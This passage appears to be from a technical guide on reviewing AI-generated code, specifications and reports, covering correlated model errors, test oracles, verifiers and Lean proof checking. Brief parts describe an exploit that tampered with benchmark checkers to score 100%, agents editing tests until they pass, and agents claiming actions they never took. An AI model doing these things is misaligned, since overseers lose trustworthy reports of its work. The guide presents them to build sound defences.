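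*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with a reference program's.

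The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right result on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding made the results differ in borderline cases. Each program also had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of the two.

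Differences in the programmers' backgrounds did little to prevent common faults. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several. Knight and Leveson rejected the explanation, often given in later papers, that ambiguous specifications caused these results. An earlier project had already exposed the ambiguities in the specification, and the common faults came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical methods.

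### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Versions can fail together even if their authors never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built this into a model. They assign each input an intensity, which can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions written separately then both fail on that input with a probability equal to the intensity squared. Averaged over all inputs:

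chance that both fail = (average intensity)² + variance of the intensity

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If the two attempts failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only the square of the average difficulty, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose each version fails on 10% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together on 1% of them. If instead 80% of inputs never cause a failure and each version fails on a random half of the other 20%, each still fails on 10% overall, but the two fail together on 5%. Majority voting also raises the failure rate on the hardest inputs. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority of three versions will fail on it 65% of the time.

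Removing the author's conversation doesn't make a same-model reviewer independent. A fresh context separates the two runs, as Knight and Leveson separated their programmers, but the task is just as hard the second time. The two runs also share their training, so they may both struggle with an input that is hard for that model in particular.

Voting can still be worthwhile. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, reanalyzed the data from the 27 programs and found that a majority vote of three cut the average probability of failure by a factor of 19. They disputed the claim that this benefit grows as the versions improve. In a second data set, the benefit tended to be smaller where the versions were more reliable.

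### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to five agent products running 23 models and asked each combination for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

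Most of the faults were in two of the 15 launch conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. A program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

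The specification was also ambiguous about whether a program should measure an angle directly or work from the angle that completes it to 360 degrees. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the experiment's comparison function ignores small differences, so the methods gave different results in borderline cases. Versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis suggests that hard geometry mattered more than unclear wording, which matches what Knight and Leveson found. The distinction matters for a reviewer because a person can clarify an ambiguous rule, but nothing in the specification needs fixing if the model chooses the wrong circle.

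Voting helped despite the shared faults. The average version failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three on 131. About 68% of all possible groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Voting was best at removing rare, severe failures. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group on 419.

The experiment provides less evidence about two runs of one model, because each combination of product, model and language produced only one program. The closest comparison is between pairs of programs from the same product and pairs from different products. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of same-product pairs and 55% of different-product pairs.

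### Groups of programs from one model

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared repeated attempts by one model with attempts by several. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages and with three kinds of prompt, five times for each combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, formed groups of three or five from the rest, and let each group vote.

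They measured how much of the possible benefit each vote achieved:

effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain if failures were independent

Suppose single programs are right 80% of the time and a vote would be right 90% of the time with independent failures. If the vote is actually right 84% of the time, its effectiveness is 0.4. The table shows the effectiveness of groups whose programs all came from the same model, language or prompt, and of groups that mixed them.

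| What the programs share or mix | Groups of three, same | Groups of three, mixed | Groups of five, same | Groups of five, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Voting among programs from one model achieved about a quarter of the gain that would be expected if the programs were independent. Mixing models raised this to 44%. Prompting made hardly any difference.

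In the same study, groups of programs from one model were right more often than mixed groups (92% against 90% in threes, and 94% against 91% in fives), but this difference comes from the entry tests. If a strong model has ten programs left after the tests on one problem and a weak model has four, the strong model's programs can form 120 different groups of three and the weak model's only four. The average for same-model groups therefore mostly describes strong models, which are right more often with or without a vote. No group improved on the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time alone, while the best pairing of models reached 97%.

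These results are somewhat too pessimistic for a reviewer that compares outputs. Nogueira and colleagues counted two programs as failing together if both failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed. Such a reviewer would notice the difference and look into it.

But different wrong outputs can also have a common cause. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, the 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored where the values were. Settling such a disagreement by picking one of the two outputs would usually mean picking a wrong one.

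### Mistakes that different models share

Models from different developers are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched only a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% for random errors. Accurate models tended to share errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

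The same study shows how this distorts a review. It used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Models weaker than the judge scored too high, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Stronger models scored too low, because the judge rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong.

Studies from 2026 find the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

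*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) expresses the loss as a number of independent judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the standard formula for their effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Among the most accurate judges the correlation was 0.56, which would make ten judges equivalent to fewer than two. These judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence predicts, even when they came from different companies. Mixing frontier models with open ones gave the best results. A team limited to one model loses less than it might expect, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.44 shows that it still loses something.

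### Changing how the model works the second time

A team with only one model can try to lower the repeat rate by making the second attempt differ from the first. The evidence is strongest for having the model write in another language, weaker for using another method and weakest for rewording the prompt.

**Another programming language.** *PerfArena* (2026) had models solve contest problems in seven programming languages. Of 1,287 combinations of a model and a problem, the model was right in every language in 89.2%, in only some languages in 10.3%, and in none in 0.5%. So when a model failed in one language, it nearly always succeeded in at least one other. Each model had only one attempt per language, so some failures may have been bad luck that another try in the same language would have fixed. Others may have come from programs running out of time in a slow language.

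*Python is Not Always the Best Choice* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had a model answer reasoning questions by writing programs, and compared a majority vote of five Python programs with a majority vote of one program in each of five languages. With the version of ChatGPT tested, switching from Python alone to five languages raised accuracy from 72.8% to 77.4%. The gain was smaller against the best single language, JavaScript, which scored 73.9%. With Code Llama, it was almost nothing.

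One of their examples shows why a different programming language can help. The question asks for the date one year before March 31, 2008. Python's standard tool for adding and subtracting dates has no unit for years, so the model subtracted 365 days. Because 2008 was a leap year, it got April 1, 2007, a day late. In R and JavaScript, it subtracted a year directly and got the right date.

Using a different language removes mistakes of this kind but not misunderstandings of the task, such as the circle mistake, which is as easy to make in Rust as in Pascal. In the missile experiment, 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

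A formal specification states in logic what a program must do, so that software can check the program against it. Models now write such specifications from ordinary descriptions, which they can misread. One task was to specify a program that returns the last position in a list where an item is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications by Qwen3.6-Flash, five were right and eight shared a fault that allowed −1 for any list, so a vote for the most common version would choose the faulty one.

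Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, make the model express the task in two small languages that they build for it:

1. The model writes ten specifications in a standard logical language.
2. A program cuts them into fragments and makes two new vocabularies out of the pieces. Each can express all ten specifications, but a specification has a differently shaped structure in each. The model therefore can't get from one to the other by swapping words.
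3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares them. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

This study measured repeated errors directly. When two specifications were both wrong, they were equivalent 25.2% of the time in the ordinary logical language and 21.9% of the time across the two new ones. On a harder set of tasks, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%. Using two languages was not enough by itself. When each vocabulary was built from a different half of the original specifications, without controlling the structure, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15%.

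Between 44% and 69% of the specifications the new method accepted were correct, depending on the model and the tasks, compared with 26% to 63% for majority voting. The new method accepted a specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones. Majority voting accepted one for 73% and 49%, but the model's first specifications included a correct one for only 39% and 13% of tasks, so many of those it accepted had to be wrong. The new method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

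Comparing specifications across the two languages can also expose an ambiguous task. One task asked whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word, without saying what the answer should be if the first word is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications required "no" in that case. In the other, all ten required "yes". Either set alone made the answer look nearly certain, and only the comparison showed that someone had to decide how to treat an empty word.

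The reviewer can also get the same information in a different form. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, asked three small vision models questions about charts. They either drew the same data in eight styles or sampled eight answers to one drawing. Majority answers were more accurate with the eight drawings, and agreement among the answers was a better sign that they were right. Changing the software that drew the chart mattered far more than changing features such as colors or fonts. The study doesn't cover text, where the equivalent might be reordering a table or giving the raw data instead of a summary.

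A second attempt that uses a different method can expose an error, but it can also repeat it. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared reasoning in words with two methods in which the model writes code, using school mathematics problems and altered versions of them. On one altered problem, both code methods failed 9 times out of 11 and reasoning in words failed only twice, so switching methods would have exposed the error. On another, all three methods failed on every version, repeatedly giving about 162 when the answer was 342, because the model had misunderstood the problem before it began to calculate. These are only two problems, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

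Nogueira and colleagues compared three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Programs from different prompts failed on the same tests almost as often as programs from the same prompt. Mixing prompts raised the effectiveness of voting by only 0.02 to 0.03. Telling the reviewer to "think differently" is therefore unlikely to lower the repeat rate by much.

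## Checking code by running it

A model often repeats a misreading on a second attempt, but when the work is a program, part of the review can be done by running it, which doesn't depend on how the model read the task. In re-execution, the reviewer runs the code, query or calculation again and judges it by what it returns.

An interpreter, the software that runs a program, computes the output from the code and the input alone. It shares no training with the model that wrote the code, and a familiar style or a confident explanation can't change the result.

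### Where the model's opinion comes back

The model still decides which inputs to try, what the output should be and what the log of the run means, and it can be wrong about each.

A reviewer that runs the shop's code only on orders without a voucher will miss the mistake in it. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured which inputs models leave out when they write tests. Four models wrote 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. The tests covered more than 93% of the relevant true-or-false inputs, but only 38.8% of the empty ones, 34.8% of the missing (null) ones and 23.8% of the negative ones. They also hardly checked what a function does when something goes wrong, scoring 0.10 out of 1 for error handlers. Human testers also try mostly ordinary inputs. A reviewer can counter this habit by listing the unusual kinds of input for each function before writing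 tests.

Even a well-chosen input reveals nothing if the oracle, here the test's expected output, is wrong. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, separate two events that are easy to confuse. For a faulty program f, a correct program p and a test t:

- t triggers the fault if output(f, t) ≠ output(p, t)
- t detects the fault if it triggers it and output(f, t) ≠ oracle(t)

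An order with a voucher triggers the fault in the shop's code. If the test expects $72, it passes, and the fault goes undetected.

Hamidi and colleagues had five models write code for tasks from four benchmarks and collected 73,785 faulty programs. Almost any test would have exposed 43,272 of them, so running the code catches many errors easily. From the rest, they kept the hardest fault for each task, 6,066 in all. Test suites that met the usual standards of thoroughness, such as running every line, triggered 32% to 39% of these hard faults but detected only 1% to 2%. In more than nine out of ten cases where a suite triggered the fault, its expected outputs did not reveal the wrong result. Writing the expected outputs from the task description, with the code hidden, improved detection by only about 6.6% on average.

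A test log that shows no failures can mean that every test passed or that none ran. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had to drop 35 tasks taken from Terminal-Bench because the script that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. The reviewer should therefore check the raw output for how many tests ran as well as how many failed.

### What a pass certifies

"I ran it and it passed" can describe checks of very different strength. The table lists them in roughly ascending order.

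| Check | What a pass certifies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the author's command | The reported result appears again on the same machine | Whether it depends on files or settings left on that machine |
| Rerun in a clean environment | The result follows from the submitted files and the listed software | Whether the author's inputs were the ones that matter |
| Run new inputs | The program finishes on them without crashing or breaking an obvious rule | Whether the outputs are right |
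| Run tests derived from the specification alone | The outputs match the test writer's reading of the specification | Whether that reading is right, and what happens on other inputs |
| Compare with a trusted reference | The outputs match the reference on the inputs tried | Faults in the reference, and other inputs |
| Check a formal proof | The stated property holds in every case the statement covers | Whether the statement describes what the user wanted |

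A clean environment guards against tampering as well as missing software. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) describes an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three coding benchmarks. The official checkers ran their tests in an environment that the submitted work could modify, then accepted the output. A reviewer avoids this by copying only the submitted files into a new environment and taking the tests from a copy the author couldn't edit.

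A reviewer can test code on new inputs without knowing the correct outputs, because a crash or a negative price is wrong under any specification. To catch other errors, the reviewer needs expected outputs, and the specification is a better source for them than the code. If the code replaces an older program that people already rely on, the reviewer can use the old program's outputs as the expected ones and compare the two programs on thousands of inputs.

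Reference tests have faults too. According to *Veritas*, 93 developers who screened 1,699 tasks to create SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The final 500 tasks still included 26 whose tests accepted incorrect fixes.

A formal proof covers every case, which no number of tests can do. For the shop, a good statement to prove would be that a voucher always lowers the price by exactly its face value. But a model that misreads the rule would write that the price is 80% of whatever remains after subtracting the voucher. It could then prove that the faulty code satisfies this statement for every possible order, and a proof checker would accept the proof. A single test that expects the correct price of $70 would be more useful, because the faulty code would fail it.

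### Self-critique and outside checkers since 2023

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of tool-based review, suggests that much of the value of such review depends on knowing which answers are wrong. In the study, a model drafted an answer, checked it with a tool and then revised it. For mathematics problems, the model wrote short programs and checked them with an interpreter. Averaged over three sets of problems, the revisions raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 5.5 points without the interpreter and by 7.0 points with it. The gain was 12.5 points when the researchers let the model revise only the answers that were in fact wrong.

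Running the programs added 1.5 points, and knowing which answers were wrong added another 5.5. This makes sense because an interpreter shows what a program returns but not whether that is the right answer. The tool mattered more on questions of fact, where it was a search engine, which can supply the right answer. Revision there gained 7.7 points with the tool and 2.3 without it.

A program can fully check a solution to a planning problem by executing it. In Blocksworld, a standard test, the task is to rearrange stacked blocks into a given arrangement by moving one block at a time. A program called VAL executes the plan, checking that the rules allow each move and that the plan reaches the goal. Researchers call such a checker sound, meaning that its verdicts are reliable.

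Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 of these problems. It solved 40 in one attempt, 55 when it criticized and revised its own plans, and 88 when VAL did the checking. When GPT-4 checked its own plans, it approved 38 of the 45 that were still invalid at the end.

That approval rate overstates how often GPT-4 misjudged a single plan, because the loop stopped as soon as it approved one. In a later study by the same research group, GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans, or 18.6%. Even at this rate, if the author in a loop produces four invalid plans in a row and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 56%.

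The later study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), covered four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it has to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The other two are Blocksworld and a disguised version of it, which replaces the names of the objects and moves with misleading ones.

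| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker reports the first error | Same question up to 15 times, with a sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four problems. In graph coloring, this happened because GPT-4 was too strict. It rejected 113 of 118 valid answers and then replaced them with worse ones. The last column shows that explaining the error was often unnecessary. Asking the same question again, with no record of earlier attempts, kept much of the gain as long as a sound checker decided when to stop.

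Self-critique has improved a lot since then. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-critique without an outside checker raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With a perfect checker, the model reached 91.5%.

The improvement came from making the model imitate execution. The prompt contained the rules for every move, and for each step of the plan the model had to look up the move's conditions, check whether they held and write out the resulting arrangement. On problems with up to seven blocks, this raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. A prompt that asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully, without the rules or the step-by-step procedure, raised it only to 57.5%. The result probably carries over to other tasks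 with short, complete rules, but most business software doesn't come with such rules.

Approving invalid plans remained the most common error. A perfect checker was still clearly better than self-critique on larger problems. With up to seven blocks, self-critique reached 79.5% and a perfect checker 92.7%. On a hard set of navigation puzzles, the figures were 43.5% and 52.3%.

Models have also become much better at writing plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning problems, against 234 for the best conventional planning program. GPT-3.5 had solved none. One valid plan by GPT-5 had 1,729 steps. Models can still return invalid plans, so the researchers ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed.

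### Tests written after the code

Outside such puzzles, the oracle is usually a set of tests, and the model that wrote the code often writes the tests too. If it can see the code while writing them, the tests can repeat the code's mistakes.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect in July 2026. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python problems. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong results, unless they failed more than half of the collection's own tests. For each task they used the solution whose fault was hardest to find. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code caught 14% of these faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote without it. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

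Both figures are low partly because the researchers selected hard faults, so the comparison between them matters more than the rates. Still, the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults. The setup was also more favorable to the tests than everyday practice, because the models could repair only tests that failed to compile. An author that edits its tests until they all pass will also change the ones that had found the fault.

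The code misleads the test writer in a specific way, which Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, demonstrate on real software. They used Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects that includes both the buggy and the repaired version of each piece of code. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 functions. Running each test on both versions shows what the test is worth:

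| Buggy version | Repaired version | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Checks behavior that the bug doesn't affect |
| Fails | Passes | Exposes the bug |
| Passes | Fails | Treats the bug as correct behavior |
| Fails | Fails | Expects something that neither version does |

An earlier study counted every test that passes on buggy code as misled by it. Most such tests also pass on the repaired code, so they are harmless, though useless for finding the bug. Under a stricter definition, which counts only tests that pass on the buggy code and fail on the repaired code, a model still wrote many more misled tests when shown the buggy code instead of the repaired code. It also wrote fewer tests that expose the bug.

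One of the bugs is in a function that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. Java can store text in several kinds of object, such as a fixed String or an editable StringBuilder. The function should compare only the contents, so "abc" in a String should equal "abc" in a StringBuilder. The buggy version uses String's own comparison, which returns true only if the other object is also a String, so it returns false for this pair.

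A model that saw this code wrote a test that puts "abc" into both kinds of object and expects false. The input triggers the bug, but the model took the expected output from the code, so the test passes on the buggy version and would fail if someone fixed the bug.

As a remedy, the researchers first have the model describe what the function is meant to do, without quoting the code. The model then writes tests from a new prompt that contains the description in place of the code. For the text comparison, the resulting test expected true and exposed the bug. Across the 318 functions, the method produced fewer tests that treat the bug as correct and substantially more that expose it. Adding the description helped little when the buggy code stayed in the prompt. The method worked better when the model had to look for logical mistakes and missing checks before writing the description. On correct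 code, it caused about as many false alarms as ordinary test writing, so a reviewer can use it without knowing whether there is a bug.

A description derived from code can include only what can be inferred about the code's purpose from its names, comments and surroundings. For a function that compares text, the name is nearly enough. But the shop's code may contain no sign that a voucher must leave the member discount intact, so a description derived from it would probably repeat the mistake. When the original request exists, the test writer should work from it instead.

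### Programs that judge the work

When a task has no ready-made tests and several results would be acceptable, the reviewer can write a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects whatever the author submits. *VerifierBench* measures how well models do this. A model receives a task and its environment, but no solution, and writes a verifier. The researchers then run the verifier on hidden solutions that they know to be valid or invalid. The benchmark has 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions across 222 tasks.

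The 19 models' verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best balanced accuracy, 81%, and the weakest model scored 55%. Reviewers who read an artifact and give an opinion err in the opposite direction, toward leniency. The verifiers' strictness doesn't make them good at spotting errors, because in the records the researchers analyzed, 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task.

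One task was to submit a credit card application and record why a customer had closed an account. GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected any solution that used an operation not on its list of permitted ones. The list left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested the verifier, but with a sample solution that didn't use that query. It also never saw the verifier accept a complete solution, because it had used up its test runs.

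Such errors survive because the verifier and the solutions that test it share the same assumptions. One verifier that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for a retail task avoided this problem. The model first carried out the requested exchange and recorded the resulting state of the shop's database, and the verifier compared submissions with that state. It accepted all nine valid solutions and rejected all eight invalid ones. Another verifier that the model wrote for the same task relied on an exchange the model had never successfully carried out, and it accepted none.

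Before relying on a verifier, a team can check that it rejects the untouched starting state and accepts two complete, working solutions that take different approaches. If possible, a person or another source should supply at least one of the solutions.

An agent can say that it canceled a booking when it didn't, and only the booking database shows whether it did. *Veritas*, a system for generating verifiers, therefore instructs the model to judge the work by comparing the environment before and after it wherever it can. The verifier consults the agent's messages only for things that the final state can't show.

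### Turning a review into a set of checks

Writing one program for a whole task makes a single wrong assumption costly. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, break the review into separate requirements and collect evidence for each. Several sessions of one model do the work, and an ordinary program computes the verdict:

1. One session turns the author's work into a list of claims before any check has run.
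2. Another derives the requirements for the final result from the task and a description of the starting state. It can't see the author's account or files, so the author can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass".
3. A critic looks for gaps in both directions: a result that would meet every requirement and still fail the task, or one that would complete the task and break a requirement.
4. For each requirement, separate sessions propose a check, run it and review whether the run answers the question.
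5. The program combines the findings. If a check crashed or could not run, the result can't count as fully verified.

The test used 89 command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. In 36 tasks, some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, and the reviewer had to pick a successful one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 30 of the 36 with this method, and in 24 when it scored written records of the attempts. Of its 180 scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so they barely distinguished one attempt from another. DeepSeek V4 Flash had reached about 28 by scoring records of its own attempts with a finer scoring method.

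The six-task lead is encouraging but uncertain. The test had only 36 tasks, and a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts was right. A method with five possible verdicts will produce more ties than one with continuous scores, so some of the 30 successes may be due to luck. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the model still interprets the task, chooses the checks and reviews the evidence. It can therefore still miss a requirement and reach a wrong verdict, although the saved commands and outputs allow someone else to find out why.

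### Confirming an answer and showing that nothing is missing

Suppose the task is to find every number x for which x² = 2x. The author divides both sides by x and answers x = 2. A reviewer who substitutes 2 gets 4 = 4 and accepts, but 0 also solves the equation. Substitution tests only the answers the author proposed, so it can't reveal a missing one. To show that the list is complete, the reviewer needs an argument that covers every number. The equation can be rewritten as x(x − 2) = 0, and a product is zero only if one of its factors is, so x must be 0 or 2.

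In *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), this difference between correctness and completeness is the basis of a scale called Verification Autonomy Levels. A check's level depends on where its standard of truth comes from and what a pass guarantees:

- Level 0: the model's own word, which guarantees nothing.
- Level 1: fixed rules taken from the text of the problem or the code, such as a required format.
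- Level 2: an independent source of truth, such as a known answer or the result of running the code. A pass shows that the proposed answer is correct.
- Level 3: a system that can decide a property in every case. A pass also shows that nothing is missing, for that property.
- Level 4: a proof system that does the same for a whole field.
- Level 5: completeness for any property whatever, which is impossible.

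More testing never raises a check from level 2 to level 3. Running a thousand orders through the shop's code can show that those thousand prices are right, but the fault may appear only when the voucher is worth more than the order. For open questions about the world, such as whether a report mentions every relevant risk, no system can determine whether the answer is complete, so a reviewer can establish at most that the claims made are correct.

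Yin places a second answer from a similar model at level 0, because the two share the sources of their errors. That is too strict if the second answer rarely repeats the first one's errors, but it is a sensible default for a team that hasn't measured how often this happens.

The scale classifies checks but doesn't predict which will find more errors. In two of Yin's four case studies, mathematics and code generation, adding verification did not improve accuracy. In one failure, the checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model under review chose the wrong subproblems to send it, so the checker's verdicts were correct but irrelevant.

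### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how far machine checking can go. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at points with real part 1/2, apart from some easily found points called the trivial zeros. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

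No person could review a text of that length, and a second session of Claude reading it would have offered only another opinion. Lean instead passes the proof to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks.

The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified four things:

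1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. The community wrote the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem Alpöge proved.
4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

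The precautions resemble those for reviewing ordinary code, with recompiling on many machines equivalent to a rerun in a clean environment. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

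The kernel is software and can have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, however, separately written programs did share faults, which is a reason not to rely on separate versions alone. Two of the checkers used here offer a stronger guarantee, because they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

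Whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis is the one question no checker could settle. The kernel would just as readily accept a proof of a much easier claim, such as that the first trillion nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Judging the statement takes people who know both number theory and Lean, and in this case they had done so before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement more than a year before the proof, whose author had no influence over the statement's wording.

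Ordinary work seldom has this advantage, because the model usually writes both the statement and the proof. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 translated plans into a formal language so that a program could check them. The verdicts were right 95.9% of the time, but some translations passed the check without fully capturing the plan's intent. Comparing statements written in two different languages, as Dai and colleagues do, can expose some of these errors. A person can catch others by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof and the best place to spend limited review time.

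## Recomputing the numbers in a report

A reviewer can check most of the numbers in a model's report against the files left by the runs that produced them, even though the report itself can't be run or given to a proof checker.

### The procedure

The reviewer needs the report, the raw records of every run and a description of what the runs were meant to test.

1. List every number with the claim it supports. The list should cover tables, charts and the summary, as well as numbers in words ("half", "twice as fast") and settings ("ten runs").
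2. Write down what each number is supposed to be: which run it comes from, what it measures, under what condition, and whether it is a single result or an average. The reviewer should take this from the report's wording, before searching the files.
3. Find the raw records for that run and condition. These are the individual outcomes, not a summary that the author's code produced.
4. Recompute the number from those records with newly written code, without consulting the author's code. This is independent derivation applied to a calculation.
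5. Compare the two values, allowing only for rounding.
6. Check that the sentence follows from the number.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes that authors provide such a list themselves, with the script, measure and comparison behind each claim. The reviewer should use it only to find the evidence, because a model that attached a number to the wrong run in its report may well make the same mistake in the list.

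### A worked example

Suppose a model tests a new version of a program that sorts customer emails by department. The old and new versions sort the same 1,200 emails, 40 of them urgent. For each email, a log records the chosen department, the correct department and the time taken. The model's report makes three claims about the new version.

| Claim in the report | Raw data | What the data support |
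|---|---|---|
| It sorts 94% of emails correctly | 1,104 correct out of 1,200 | 92% |
| It takes 0.8 seconds per email on average | 1,560 seconds in total for the new version, 960 for the old | 1.3 seconds; the old version took 0.8 |
| It is safer for urgent emails, with 3 mistakes against 5 | 3 and 5 mistakes on the 40 urgent emails | The counts are right, but the claim is too strong |

The 94% comes from a script that left out 25 emails for which the program returned no answer, so it divided by 1,175. Rerunning that script would give 94% again. New code that counts every email gives 92%. The same model could leave out the same 25 emails when it writes the new code, so the code should also print how many emails it counted, for comparison with the 1,200 in the log.

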